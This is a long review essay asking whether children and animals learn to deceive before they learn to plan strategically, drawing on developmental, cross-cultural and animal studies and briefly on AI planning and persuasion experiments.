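Ho and colleagues accept that much of what people do to influence one another is probably habit. Much apparent planning may be habit too. In Lind's simulations of tool-saving apes, stored values were enough for an ape to choose the right tool without thinking about the future. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a similar dispute about people. In a common laboratory test of planning, people who seem to think ahead could be using a more sophisticated form of learning from reward, while people who seem to act from habit could be planning with a mistaken picture of the task.

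If both abilities rest on association, neither depends on the other. Winning the cup game raises the value a learner gives to false pointing, but not the value it gives to carrying a tool. Such a learner will deceive first if it plays 20 rounds of the cup game before it sees a tool, and will seem to plan first if it gets the tool first. So the more of this behaviour association explains, the stronger the case for selection pressure over cognitive dependency.

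Even fairly sophisticated influence may not require much planning. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set a task in which a persuader could succeed only by revealing some facts and withholding others. The target had to choose among three proposals. It would reject the persuader's favourite if it learned nothing or everything, but would accept it after learning two particular facts. The persuader could sometimes see what the target knew and wanted, and otherwise had to ask.

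OpenAI's o3, an older reasoning model, tried to persuade a program that responded only to relevant facts. It did very well when it could see the target's knowledge and wishes, but no better than chance when it had to discover them. People did moderately well either way. When the targets were people, o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders, although the difference was statistically significant only when the persuaders could see what the target knew and wanted. Moore and colleagues conclude that persuasion can succeed through rhetoric, without planning around the other person's beliefs. This was one model, and withholding facts isn't quite lying, but a good deal of human deceit probably also succeeds without such planning.

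Success is harder to explain by association in newer planning experiments, which offer more than one valuable object, so past rewards alone don't identify the right one. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which children had to choose between two valuable objects, only one of which would solve a problem they had just seen. Children under five chose at chance, although they remembered the problem. Younger children's success at picking an object for later, such as a key for a locked chest, may therefore overstate how well they plan.

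Boeckle and colleagues gave crows a similar choice. They first taught the crows which of three tools worked with each of three devices. Then, using only one device, they trained the crows to see it loaded with food, choose from five objects five minutes later, and return to the device after another ten minutes. Only four of nine crows passed the training. At test, the researchers used the other two devices, so the right tool changed from trial to trial. Three of the four crows chose correctly in nine, seven and seven of ten trials, where guessing would give two. If they had gone by past reward alone, they should have kept choosing the stick that had worked with the training device. The researchers don't entirely rule out association, since the sight of each device may have brought its tool to mind.

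### Planning with nobody to deceive

A strategic planner has to describe the situation, generate possible sequences of actions, predict where they lead, and hold the results in mind to compare them. None of these steps requires misleading anyone. For example, planning a route across a city with several stops involves all of them, but doesn't require reasoning about anyone's beliefs.

Animals can also plan several steps in solitary tasks. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) gave crows a problem with several stages, each out of sight of the others. In one version, a crow had to use a stick to pull a stone out of a tube, ignore another tube that held a useless stick, and drop the stone onto a platform to release meat. Four of the 11 crows that tried this version first solved it with few errors. Wimpenny, Weir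 and colleagues (2009) observed in *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* that animals can use tools in sequence through several mechanisms. Hiding the stages, as Gruber and colleagues did, made some of the simpler ones less likely.

This doesn't completely refute the dependency reading. A crow doesn't need to deceive anyone to get meat out of a box, but it may still be able to deceive, and its ancestors may have acquired planning through deception. A clearer counterexample would be a planner that has never had anyone to deceive.

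*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports evidence of planning in an artificial agent that learned by reward to play Sokoban, a solitary puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent had no built-in planning procedure, but it had internal representations of plans that predicted the long-term effects of its actions, and changing those representations changed what it did. It also benefited from extra time to compute, as a planner should. Sokoban has no other players, so the agent could hardly have learned to plan by first learning to deceive. The result also shows that learning from reward doesn't prove that a learner has acquired only habits.

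A defender of the dependency reading could reply that strategic planning includes predicting other agents' responses, which Sokoban doesn't test. Chess does test this, because a player has to compare long sequences of moves and replies. But both players can see the whole board, and a program can choose a move by assuming the opponent will make the best available reply, without representing a false belief or trying to create one. People do set traps in chess, but they can play well without them.

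Planning around other people often requires theory of mind. If two players each have two options in each of ten rounds, there are 4¹⁰ possible courses of play, or more than a million. A player who can predict the other's choice in each round has only 1,024 to consider. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) describes a planner that works this way. It first predicts what the other agent would choose, given that agent's beliefs and goals, then updates its own beliefs to reflect the expected effects, and only then evaluates its own options. The planner is designed for cooperation, where prediction is just as useful.

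Even plans that aim to change someone's beliefs don't have to be deceptive. A robot might choose its path so that a bystander can tell where it is going. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) argues that this takes second-order theory of mind, because the robot has to estimate what the observer thinks the robot's goal is. Teachers also choose examples based on what their pupils believe. A species that taught its young a great deal and rarely competed could learn to plan around beliefs without any practice at deception.

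Honest planning of this kind may be easier. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked 40 people and six language models to give characters in a simulated scene particular beliefs by moving objects and sending the characters in and out of rooms. The people and all the models did better when the belief was true. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success were about a sixth as high when the belief was false. Slater and colleagues point out that creating a false belief involves controlling what the character doesn't see. A larger share of the false-belief tasks also involved a belief about a belief, though people seemed to find those no harder than other false-belief tasks. The participants were adults, so the result doesn't show what children learn first, but it gives no reason to expect deceptive planning to come before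 honest planning.

The dependency reading is more plausible in settings where other people may lie. *Designing and Detecting Lies by Reasoning About Other Agents* proposes that liars and lie detectors use the same reasoning. The liar estimates how likely the hearer is to see through a lie, and the hearer works out whether and how the speaker would lie. If so, someone who plans well among liars already has most of what it takes to lie. Such a planner needs to understand deceit, but she could do so without ever having deceived anyone. She could also protect herself more simply, for example by no longer trusting people who have cheated her.

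### What is left of the dependency reading

Deception and strategic planning still share prerequisites. In the ten-round game, a child needs inhibition to hold back her lie for nine rounds, working memory to keep track of the plan, and theory of mind to see why trust matters. Planning a surprise party requires much the same abilities, and planning a route requires inhibition and working memory. But these shared prerequisites don't determine whether deception or planning comes first.

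Deep search also depends on shallow search. Anyone who can compare ten-step sequences can compare single steps, so a child should be able to work out a single lie no later than she can carry out a ten-round scheme. But honest planning has the same order, since a child should be able to pack one item for a trip no later than she can plan the whole trip. We therefore can't infer from this dependency whether a single lie comes before a long honest plan.

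Which comes first depends on how quickly the underlying abilities develop. Suppose a child can think one step ahead at age two and five steps ahead at eight, and grasps other people's beliefs at four. She will be able to lie deliberately at four and make five-step plans at eight. If she grasped beliefs only at nine, the order would reverse for any plan that doesn't involve other minds. Most children may therefore lie before they plan strategically simply because they understand beliefs before they can think many steps ahead. The best test of this explanation would be a child who could think many steps ahead but was slow to understand beliefs.

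## What do training experiments and individual differences in children show?

Researchers have taught children about beliefs, or rewarded them for deceiving, and looked at what changed, because a child who can think many steps ahead but is slow to understand beliefs would be hard to find. If training one ability improves another, that can show that the trained ability affects the other, but it can't prove that the other depends on it.

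Most of these experiments use a version of the cup game in which the child hides the treat herself. The adult always looks where she points, so she wins only if she lies.

### Teaching honest children about beliefs

The first of these experiments was *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015), by Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, the researchers selected 42 children, about three years old, who had told the truth in all ten rounds of the game. They randomly assigned the children to two groups, and each group had six training sessions, one every other day. One group learned about beliefs. In one task, a child looked inside a pencil box, found no pencils, and had to work out what someone else would expect to find there. The other group did tasks about quantities.

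After the training, the children who had learned about beliefs lied in about six of ten rounds, while the others lied in fewer than two, as South Carolina Public Radio's *Is Your 4-Year-Old A Liar?* (2015) reports. Only the first group improved on theory-of-mind tests. The difference in lying lasted more than a month.

Because the researchers assigned the children at random, this is good evidence that learning about beliefs makes children more likely to lie. The experiment doesn't establish psychologist Tania Lombrozo's stronger conclusion, in the radio station's article, that a basic theory of mind is a prerequisite for verbal deception. The researchers repeated the game on six consecutive days after the training, and both groups lied more as the days went on, according to *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024).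 So some children came to lie without any lessons about beliefs. They may already have had just enough theory of mind, in which case it could still be a prerequisite, or they may have grown tired of losing, in which case the lessons only sped up what the rewards would have produced anyway.

It is also unclear whether the children were at first unable to lie or just unwilling. Two of the researchers behind these games, Ding and Gail Heyman, examined this problem in *The Permission Paradox* (2026), which reports three studies of 279 Singaporean children aged three to six. They expected that giving children explicit permission to deceive would ease their moral worries and lead to more lying, but it could make them more honest. PsyPost's *Children are less likely to use deception after being given permission* suggests a strategic explanation. A child who has permission to lie may conclude that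 the adult now expects a lie, so telling the truth would be more likely to fool the adult. This reasoning takes some sophistication, so it is more plausible for six-year-olds than for three-year-olds. Whatever the explanation, how often a child lies in these games depends on more than the ability to lie.

Gao and colleagues ran a similar training experiment with 66 children aged nine and ten. They chose children who had not pretended to like a disappointing gift and gave them one lesson a week for four weeks. One group discussed stories about characters' beliefs and the other discussed stories about physical events. Two weeks after the lessons, the first group was more likely to tell a polite lie about a gift, but six months later the difference had faded.

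This experiment is harder to interpret than the one with three-year-olds. Each group had its own teacher, so the teachers may account for some of the difference. The lessons about beliefs also came close to teaching deception itself, because they included stories about persuasion and double bluff, and questions about what a character could say to change another's mind.

### Ten days of a game that rewards lying

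In *Young children discover how to deceive in 10 days* (Ding, Heyman and colleagues, 2018), children who were 34.7 months old on average played ten rounds of the hiding game a day for ten days, without any training. The researchers identified three groups by how quickly the children discovered deception. The table gives the share of rounds in which the children deceived the adult, as reported in Quartz's *Psychologists say kids with the skills to succeed in life are better at lying too*.

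| Group | Day 1 | In between | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 35% | 100% from day 2 | 100% |
| Intermediate | 0% | 67% by day 4, 100% by day 8 | 100% |
| Slow | 0% | Small gains | 41% |
| All children | 12% | 50% on day 2, 64% by day 4 | 84% |

We can estimate the size of each group from these figures. On the first day, only the fast group deceived at all, so it must have included about a third of the children to bring the overall average to 12%. On the last day, only the slow group fell short of 100%, so it must have included just over a quarter. That leaves about two-fifths in the intermediate group.

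A child who pointed at random would deceive the adult half the time, so the 12% deception rate on the first day means that most children were consistently honest, not confused. On the second day, the fast group lied in every round and the others lied in about a quarter of rounds on average, so the overall rate of 50% doesn't mean that the children had started guessing.

Such an abrupt change could come from a sudden insight into other people's beliefs or from habit. Honest pointing never earns a reward in this game, so a single win with false pointing may be enough to make a child who learns only from rewards prefer it from then on.

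Habit doesn't explain as well which children learned fastest. Ding and colleagues found that children with better theory of mind and executive function discovered deception sooner. Executive function could help even a child who learns by habit, because she has to resist pointing to the treat before she can find out that false pointing works. But theory of mind wouldn't help her, so at least some of the children were probably thinking about what the adult would believe, unless the theory-of-mind tests were measuring something else, such as language skills.

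The game seems to have led children to deceive earlier than usual. In an article about the study, Heyman writes that most children work out how to deceive at around three and a half. Most children in the study did so around their third birthday, within a few days of having a reason to. They can't have matured much in so short a time, so the reward must be the main reason they began to deceive. The selection reading predicts this when an environment starts rewarding deception.

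But the same reward worked within a day for some children and only partly after ten days for others, and the children's cognitive skills helped predict the difference. This fits the idea that deception depends on theory of mind and executive function. Heyman makes this claim when she writes that competitive games help children discover deception "once they have the underlying cognitive skills". But a link between these skills and speed does not establish such a threshold. Researchers would have to show that children below some level of skill never discover deception, however long they play.

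Even if such a threshold exists, it would support only part of the dependency reading. It would mean that deception depends on theory of mind and executive function, but not that strategic planning depends on deception.

A later study of 92 children aged three to five, *Give and take* (2022), also used ten sessions of a hiding game. These children divided more sharply into two groups. One never deceived the adult, while the other did so about 85% of the time. Rewards alone were therefore not enough to get some children to deceive, at least over ten sessions. Those who deceived had higher theory-of-mind scores. When retested 15 months later, the children deceived more than 80% of the time, and deception was no longer related to theory of mind. By then, nearly all of them may have had enough theory of mind for the game.

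### Does deceiving improve theory of mind?

Practicing deception may also improve the abilities it uses. The University of Toronto's *Learning to lie has cognitive benefits* describes an experiment with 42 children who were about 40 months old and at first showed no ability to lie. Over four days, each child hid a treat in one hand and indicated a hand to an adult. The researchers taught only one of two groups to win by lying. The children who learned to lie then did better on tests of theory of mind and executive function.

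If this effect is real, deception could help children plan better by strengthening their self-control. That would be facilitation, since children could also strengthen self-control in other ways, such as playing games where they have to wait their turn.

Wang, Gao and Shao (2024) argue in *Earlier false belief understanding predicts later lie-telling behavior in preschool children* that the evidence that theory of mind leads to lying is stronger than the evidence for the reverse. They note that lessons about beliefs still affected lying a month later, whereas children who were taught to lie were tested only the day after their lessons ended. The improvement in theory of mind could have been a brief effect of practice. The children who had learned to lie had presumably also won far more treats, so they may have been in a better mood for the tests. Theory of mind also improved over the ten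 sessions in *Give and take*, but children improve with age and repeated testing anyway.

Wang and colleagues tried to find the direction of influence by testing 104 Chinese children three times, four months apart. The children were four and a half on average. The method, called a cross-lagged model, predicts each ability from earlier measurements of both:

later lying = a × earlier lying + b × earlier false-belief understanding + other factors

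later false-belief understanding = c × earlier false-belief understanding + d × earlier lying + other factors

If theory of mind leads to lying, it should predict more lying, and if lying improves theory of mind, lying should predict better theory of mind. Wang and colleagues found that theory of mind predicted more lying, but lying did not significantly predict theory of mind, after allowing for age, gender, family background, verbal ability and inhibitory control.

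That is some evidence against an effect of lying on theory of mind, but it isn't conclusive. Wang and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect a medium effect, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.36. Correlations in this field are usually smaller, so the researchers could easily have missed a real effect.

Earlier longitudinal studies also disagree with one another. In one by Zhao and colleagues (2021), as described by Wang and colleagues, three- and four-year-olds who understood that people can want different things were more likely to lie four months later, but false-belief understanding did not predict lying. Talwar and colleagues (2019) tested children at four and again at six, and found no link between lying and theory of mind. Theory of mind probably helps children start lying, but they may need only its simpler parts. To win at the cup game, it may be enough to realise that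 the adult wants the treat and doesn't know where it is.

### Why the correlations are small

The link between lying and theory of mind is weak. *Lying and Theory of Mind* (Lee and Imuta, 2021) combined 81 studies of 7,826 children aged 2 to 14 and found a correlation of 0.23. A second meta-analysis from the same year combined 47 papers on 5,099 people aged 2 to 19. It found correlations of 0.17 between lying and theory of mind and 0.13 between lying and executive function.

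If scores on both measures are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.23 means that a child with above-average theory of mind has about a 57% chance of lying more than average, compared with about 43% for a child with below-average theory of mind.

A strict prerequisite should usually produce a stronger link. Suppose that half the children in a sample have theory of mind, that no child without it can lie, and that a share *q* of the children who have it do lie. The correlation between having theory of mind and lying is then

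√(q / (2 − q)).

If half of the children who have theory of mind lie, the correlation is 0.58. It falls to 0.23 only if a tenth of them lie, a far smaller share than in most of the experiments above.

Unreliable tests could explain the difference, but only if they were quite unreliable. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between children. If both tests had a reliability of 0.4, a true correlation of 0.58 would appear as 0.23. Reliability that low is possible when the false-belief test has only one or two questions, especially if the test of lying is a single denial.

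Sampling may also make the link between theory of mind and lying look weaker than it is. In the peeking experiments, only children who break the rule have anything to lie about. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* cites a study in which preschoolers with better theory of mind were less likely to cheat, which would leave fewer of the most capable children among the potential liars. And at any age, a child who can lie may decide not to. The small correlations therefore do not rule out a prerequisite, but they make it less likely that children need to pass the usual false-belief tests before they can lie.

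### Keeping up a lie

Executive function seems to matter more for keeping up a lie than for telling one. In the meta-analysis of 47 papers, executive function correlated significantly less strongly with children's initial lies than with their ability to maintain them. A child can deny something in one word, but maintaining the denial means answering further questions as an innocent person would.

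Białecka-Pikul and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Evans, Xu and Lee in which four-year-olds with better inhibitory control kept their stories more consistent. In another 2011 study, Evans and Lee tested children aged 8 to 16. Those with better executive skills told more sophisticated lies but were no more or less likely to lie. Whether children lie may depend more on what they expect to gain or lose, while executive skills help them lie well.

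The most direct evidence about planning comes from a 2020 study by O'Connor and colleagues, summarised in Hamzagic's *The emerging ability to maintain lies in pre-school aged children*. The researchers asked 93 children aged three and four not to peek at a toy elephant while an adult was away. Fifty peeked and lied, but only 18 of those 50 then avoided naming the elephant, which would have given them away. The children also took four cognitive tests, including a simplified Tower of London puzzle.

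Children who did better on the puzzle were better at keeping up the lie. So were children who did better on a test of inhibition in which they had to say "day" to a picture of night and "night" to a picture of day. But a second test of inhibition and a test of verbal working memory showed no such link.

This could mean planning helps children maintain lies. It could also mean children do better on both tasks when they stop to think, since the first answer that comes to mind is the elephant and the first move in the puzzle may be a bad one. As Hamzagic points out, the researchers scored the puzzle by time and number of moves, neither of which measures planning directly. The result also needs repeating because there were only 18 successful liars.

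If planning does help children maintain lies, it helps with a sophisticated kind of deception. Support for the dependency explanation would instead require evidence that children can't learn to plan strategically until they can deceive.

### An experiment that would test planning directly

None of these experiments taught children to plan and then measured deception, or taught them to deceive and then tested whether they could plan several steps ahead. The four-day course in lying comes closest, because it seemed to improve executive function, which planning draws on. But a child with better self-control can't necessarily compare long sequences of moves.

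A more direct experiment would begin with children who never lie in the cup game, even when telling the truth means losing the treat. The researchers would teach half of them a simple board game that, like chess, requires planning several moves ahead and predicting an opponent's replies but not misleading anyone. All the children would then play the cup game for ten days. If some learned to plan in the board game but still couldn't deceive to win the treat, that would show that strategic planning does not depend on deception.

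The dependency reading predicts that these children would fail to learn the board game until they could deceive. But failure would be hard to interpret, because three-year-olds may be unable to keep several moves in mind. The researchers would therefore need a second group of children, of the same age and with similar working memory, who already lied in the cup game. If that group learned the board game and the honest children didn't, that would support the dependency reading, though the researchers would still have to check that the two groups didn't differ in theory of mind.

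## Does the order change with culture and upbringing?

If upbringing determines which abilities come first, children who grow up differently should acquire them in a different order. The best-documented example of such a difference is the reversal within theory of mind mentioned earlier, but it involves neither lying nor planning.

### Two steps that change places

In 2004, Wellman and his colleague David Liu published a scale that tests five things children learn about other people's minds. The table shows the order in which most children pass the tasks.

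| What the child understands | Example | United States and Australia | China and Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| People want different things | Someone else may not want the cake | 1st | 1st |
| People have different opinions | Two people disagree about where a pet is | 2nd | 3rd |
| People don't know what they haven't seen | Someone who hasn't looked in a box doesn't know what it holds | 3rd | 2nd |
| People can believe something false | Someone expects sweets in a sweet box that holds something else | 4th | 4th |
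| People can hide their feelings | A boy makes his face look different from how he feels | 5th | 5th |

*Scaling of Theory-of-Mind Understandings in Chinese Children* (2006) first reported the reversal, comparing 140 children in Beijing with 135 English-speaking children in the United States and Australia. Children who pass both of the middle tasks, knowledge and opinions, or neither, don't show which comes first, so Shahaeian (2013), in *Developing an Understanding of Mind*, looks only at those who passed one of the two. In Beijing, 18 of 28 such children passed the knowledge task, while in the United States, 15 of 22 passed the opinions task.

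Shahaeian, Peterson and colleagues (2011), in *Culture and the sequence of steps in theory of mind development*, found a sharper contrast between 58 children in Shiraz, Iran, and 77 in Brisbane, Australia. Of the children who passed only one of the middle tasks, 26 of 28 Iranians passed the knowledge task and 15 of 23 Australians passed the opinions task. (The text gives the Australian count as 18, but only 15 fits the stated 65% and the test statistic.) The two groups passed a similar number of tasks overall, though the Australians did better on false belief.

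Shahaeian and colleagues had predicted this result because many Iranian and Chinese parents encourage children to respect their elders, avoid disputes and acquire knowledge, while many Australian and American parents encourage them to voice their own opinions. The Iranian children helped to rule out two other explanations. The Beijing children grew up under China's one-child policy, so they may have had fewer quarrels with siblings from which to learn that opinions differ. But nearly half of the Iranian children had siblings, and they followed the same order as those without. The Beijing researchers had also replaced the pet in the opinions task with a coat, which might have made the task harder, but the Iranian children heard the original version.

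The researchers did not measure how parents in either country raised their children. In a later study of Iranian families, Shahaeian asked parents how they would handle everyday situations with their children. The children of parents who more often reported a response she calls "Silence" did worse on the opinions task. This fits the explanation, but it is only a correlation. A child who has learned not to contradict people may also be reluctant to say that someone disagrees with her, even if she understands that people can disagree.

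Some children in every group didn't follow their own country's usual order. Guessing could explain these exceptions, but not why most children in Shiraz showed one order and most in Brisbane showed the reverse. So the reversal seems to be real, and upbringing probably influences which of the two middle steps comes first.

The other three steps stayed where they were. This could be because later steps depend on earlier ones, or because the later steps are harder in every culture. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes the sequence as generally accepted but says it is still uncertain whether each stage is causally necessary. The two steps that moved were next to each other, so a small difference in emphasis may have been enough to reverse them. Children tell simple lies years before they make long plans, so reversing that order would take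 a much larger effect.

### Rare deception among the Hai||om

Upbringing might also affect how much a child gains by deceiving. The Hai||om of northern Namibia, who until recently were hunter-gatherers, expect people to share what they have when asked. Stengelin, Hepach and Haun (2020), in *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests*, reasoned that children who expect to share their winnings have less to gain by deceiving a rival.

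Sixty-four Hai||om children aged four to eight took part, in pairs who knew each other well. In each round, an adult hid sweets in one of two plastic balls and showed one child, the sender, where they were. The sender placed a stick beside one of the balls as a hint, then turned away while the other child, the receiver, chose a ball. In the cooperative version, both children won if the receiver chose correctly. In the competitive version, the receiver won the sweets by choosing correctly; otherwise the sender won them. Each child gave two hints and received two, and nobody learned the results until all four rounds were over.

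False hints were rare in both versions, with no statistically significant difference between the two (p = .299). But receivers went against the hint more often when they were competing (p = .007). Stengelin and colleagues contrast these results with earlier studies of Western children, who often deceived and mistrusted their competitors.

The sharing norm can't explain this pattern by itself. Suppose the winner always gives 40% of the sweet to the loser. Either player then gets only 0.2 of a sweet more by winning than by losing, so receivers should have as little reason to mistrust as senders have to deceive. Stengelin and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Reputation could help to solve it. The receiver chose in private, while a sender who gave a false hint risked losing a friend's trust, so the same small gain might be enough reason to mistrust but not to deceive.

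If reputation matters that much, it may explain the children's honesty without the sharing norm. In the earlier studies, Western children played against unfamiliar adults or puppets, and they too might be more honest with a friend. Stengelin and colleagues did not run the same game with Western children, so they can't separate the effect of culture from the effect of playing with a friend.

The children also had little chance to discover that lying helps, because they gave only two hints each and didn't find out whether these had worked. Even the children who learned to deceive in ten days rarely did so on the first day, though they were much younger. The sample was also small. Each version of the game produced about 64 hints, so if about a fifth were false, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points would not have been statistically significant.

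Stengelin and colleagues consider it possible that some of the honest hints were double bluffs, meant for a receiver who would disbelieve them. In that case, they would expect false hints to become more common with age before double bluffs replaced them, but they found no change with age.

The remaining possibility is that the children were unable to deceive. Stengelin and colleagues think this is unlikely, because children who mistrust a competitor's hint seem to understand that the competitor might mislead them. But their other research complicates this argument. In *Cultural variation in young children’s social motivation for peer collaboration*, Stengelin, Hepach and Haun (2020) gave a version of the five-step scale to 240 children aged three to eight. German children passed an average of 3.43 tasks, Hai||om children 2.03, and children from the Ovambo, a Namibian farming and herding people,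 1.15. False belief comes fourth in both known orders, so many of the Hai||om children had probably not reached it.

These scores may underestimate the Namibian children. In the tasks, an adult asks questions about made-up characters, which may seem strange to children who learn mainly by watching and joining in. A child may also be able to give a false hint without passing a false-belief test, as many younger children elsewhere do. So the Hai||om children could probably deceive, but the study doesn't establish this.

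### A school where lying pays

Upbringing can also make lying more rewarding. Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee compared three- and four-year-olds at two West African schools, as described in the University of Toronto's *Harsh discipline fosters dishonesty in young children* (2011). According to *Punitive environments encourage children to tell lies* (2018), the 84 children lived in the same neighbourhood and had similar scores on cognitive tests. But at one school, adults routinely slapped, beat or pinched children for minor offences such as forgetting a pencil. Its pupils were more likely to lie to conceal their misbehaviour, and their lies were more convincing.

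A simple calculation shows why harsh punishment might have both effects. Suppose a child who confesses receives punishment P, and a child whose lie fails receives P plus an extra punishment E for lying. If the adult believes her with probability p, lying costs her (1 − p)(P + E) on average. She should therefore lie if

p > E / (P + E).

If P is 1 and E is 2, lying is worthwhile only if she has more than a two-thirds chance of being believed. If P rises to 10 and E stays at 2, a chance of just over one in six is enough, so even a poor liar does better by lying. If the school also raises E to 20, the threshold returns to two-thirds. Skill then matters more than it did at first, because a 10-percentage-point increase in her chance of being believed reduces her expected punishment by 3 units instead of 0.3.

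Real three-year-olds are unlikely to weigh their options this carefully. Carol Church, writing for the University of Florida, says that Talwar and Lee attribute the lies to a learned fear of being hit. Fear could produce the same pattern without any calculation.

Talwar and Lee could not ethically assign children to a harsh school, so the families may have differed in other ways. Parents who chose the harsh school may also have punished their children more at home. Research on parenting gives less consistent results. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* cites links between harsh discipline and cheating among students, but also a study of preschoolers that found no link between cheating and parents' own reports of how they raised their children. Students' accounts of how they were raised may differ considerably from their parents' accounts.

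Experiments give some support to the idea that adults' behaviour matters. After an experiment with 372 children aged four to eight, researchers concluded that threatening to punish children for lying is a poor way to get the truth (McGill University, 2014). In another experiment, with 186 children aged three to seven, an experimenter first lied to about half of the children, who were then more likely to cheat and lie themselves (UC San Diego, *lied to children more likely to cheat and lie*).

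### Having an ability and using it

The experimenter who lied to the children in the San Diego experiment must have changed how willing they were to lie, since they couldn't have acquired the ability in a few minutes. Most cultural differences in how often children deceive may also be differences in willingness.

The dependency reading requires only that a child be able to deceive, even if she never does. A Hai||om child who planned well but always gave honest hints would therefore refute it only if she couldn't deceive even with a good reason and plenty of practice.

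One way to tell whether children who deceive less lack the ability or just use it less is to change the incentive and see how long the difference lasts. Hai||om children could play a competitive game against a stranger for ten days, learning the result of each round immediately. If they soon deceived as often as German children in the same game, they probably already had the ability but used it less. If they still deceived less often after many losses, they might lack part of the ability.

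The school comparison is harder to classify. Children who are often afraid of punishment get more practice at lying, so they may become better at it. But the children at the gentler school may have been able to lie just as convincingly and not tried as hard. Both explanations fit the selection reading, since deception increases where the environment rewards it, but neither shows that the environment can make planning come first.

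The reversal on the theory-of-mind scale is better evidence that children can acquire these abilities in a different order. In the tasks, children say what another person will think or do, and they gain nothing by hiding that they know. Some children may be reluctant to talk about disagreement, but otherwise the most natural explanation is that children learn earlier what the adults around them emphasise.

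### Learning to deceive with other people

In *Getting back to the rough ground*, Reddy (2007) argues that deception grows out of everyday engagement with other people, not from a sudden discovery that beliefs can be false. She takes a classification of deception in apes and monkeys and applies it to infants and toddlers, using parents' reports and observations of family life. One eight-month-old boy usually waited until his mother had gone into the kitchen before heading for a curtain he wasn't allowed to play with. An 11-month-old girl held her mother's gaze while throwing unwanted toast behind her. From about nine months, infants offered an object and then snatched it back with a smile.

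In Reddy's account, an infant does something that briefly misleads a parent, notices the parent's surprise or alarm, and feels something in response, such as enjoyment. This encourages her to try variations. Her first deceptions, such as fake crying, involve only her and the person in front of her. Later ones involve more distant things, as when she draws attention to one place so that she can do something in another. She never needs a theory of false beliefs, because she can see and feel how the other person reacts.

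The strongest evidence concerns slightly older children. Reddy describes research in which parents recorded their children's lies over six months. Six children who passed every false-belief test told the same range of lies as six who failed every one. Another six failed at the beginning and passed by the end, but their lies didn't become more frequent. These groups are too small to rule out a moderate effect of false-belief understanding, and the training experiments suggest that there is one. But the results make it unlikely that children have to be able to pass the tests before they can lie.

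The evidence about infants is weaker because it relies heavily on how parents interpret their children's behaviour. Reddy also counts acts that only might have misled someone, because parents are rarely fooled for long. Her examples of infants who hold a parent's gaze come from just two children. The boy who waited for his mother to leave the room may have been deceiving her, but he was also planning in a simple sense, since he put off what he wanted to do until she couldn't stop him.

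Reddy's account fits the selection reading fairly well if the rewards for deception include more than success. She cites observations that children's lies do not generally succeed, so success alone is unlikely to keep children lying. But a parent's laughter or surprise may reward an infant even when the trick fails. If so, infants should deceive less, or in different ways, where adults play with them less. Hai||om children spend much of their time in mixed-age groups, though, so other children might provide these reactions instead.

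Reddy also suggests that children who can't deceive someone face to face may have trouble with more distant kinds of deception. This would explain why face-to-face deception comes first, but it gives no reason to think that planning depends on deception.

### Where planning might come first

None of these studies measured both deception and planning, so they can't show whether any culture reverses the order of the two. Sabbagh and colleagues (2006) came closest by comparing American and Chinese four-year-olds on executive function and theory of mind, which deception and planning both draw on. The Chinese children were ahead in executive function but not in theory of mind, after allowing for age and verbal ability. *The reciprocal relationship between executive function and theory of mind* cites this as one of several cases in which the two don't advance together.

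Good executive function is therefore not enough to produce an early understanding of beliefs. Language and conversation probably also contribute. In *Does Parental Mind‐Mindedness Account for Cross‐Cultural Differences in Preschoolers’ Theory of Mind?*, Hughes, Devine and Wang (2017) found that British preschoolers did better on theory-of-mind tests than children in Hong Kong. Differences in how much parents tended to think of their children in terms of thoughts and feelings accounted for the gap. In *The roles of language and executive function*, Li and Leung (2024) tested 160 Mandarin-speaking children and found that language predicted false-belief understanding even after controlling for age and executive function.

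A culture that strengthens self-control but talks less about minds might therefore lead children to plan earlier relative to when they deceive. But the known differences are probably too small to reverse the order. Shahaeian cites studies in which the average age for passing false-belief tests differed between countries by up to two years. The child in the earlier example understands beliefs at four and can plan five steps ahead at eight. With a two-year delay, she would understand beliefs at six, still before she could plan that far ahead.

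Comparing communities directly would be more informative. Stengelin and colleagues report that Ovambo parents often give young children household tasks without much supervision. This may reward planning at a young age, especially if an errand has several stages. Researchers could test whether these children plan further ahead than German children of the same age, and whether any of them plan ahead before they can deceive.

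A larger gap may exist within a single culture. Deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign fluently miss much of the family's talk about thoughts and feelings. Wellman reports that deaf children of hearing parents in the United States and Australia go through the five steps in the same order as hearing children, but often take until adolescence to reach what hearing children reach in preschool. Early cochlear implants are reducing this delay. Some of these children may learn to plan many steps ahead while they still fail false-belief tests, a combination that seemed hard to find.

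These children would be good candidates for the board-game experiment proposed earlier, though they might well learn to deceive using only the simpler parts of theory of mind. Limited access to language could also slow the development of their planning, so the researchers would have to measure it rather than assume it was normal.

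## Did social competition reward deception first in primates?

Differences between human cultures may be too small to reverse the order in which deception and planning appear, but other primates differ much more in how they live. Some forage alone, while others live in groups of dozens. Comparing primate species might therefore show whether social rewards decide which ability comes first.

### From rivals to larger brains

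Primates live in groups, perhaps for protection from predators, so each animal lives among rivals for food, mates and rank. According to the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, those that outwit their rivals leave more offspring, and selection favours the larger brains that help them do it. Their descendants then face cleverer rivals, and the competition escalates.

Baimel, Juda and colleagues (2021), in *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?*, describe the human version of this contest as selection favouring whoever can reason one step further than the others. On the selection-pressure explanation, simple tricks would therefore come first, because they work while rivals are naive, and longer plans would become useful only once rivals see through those tricks.

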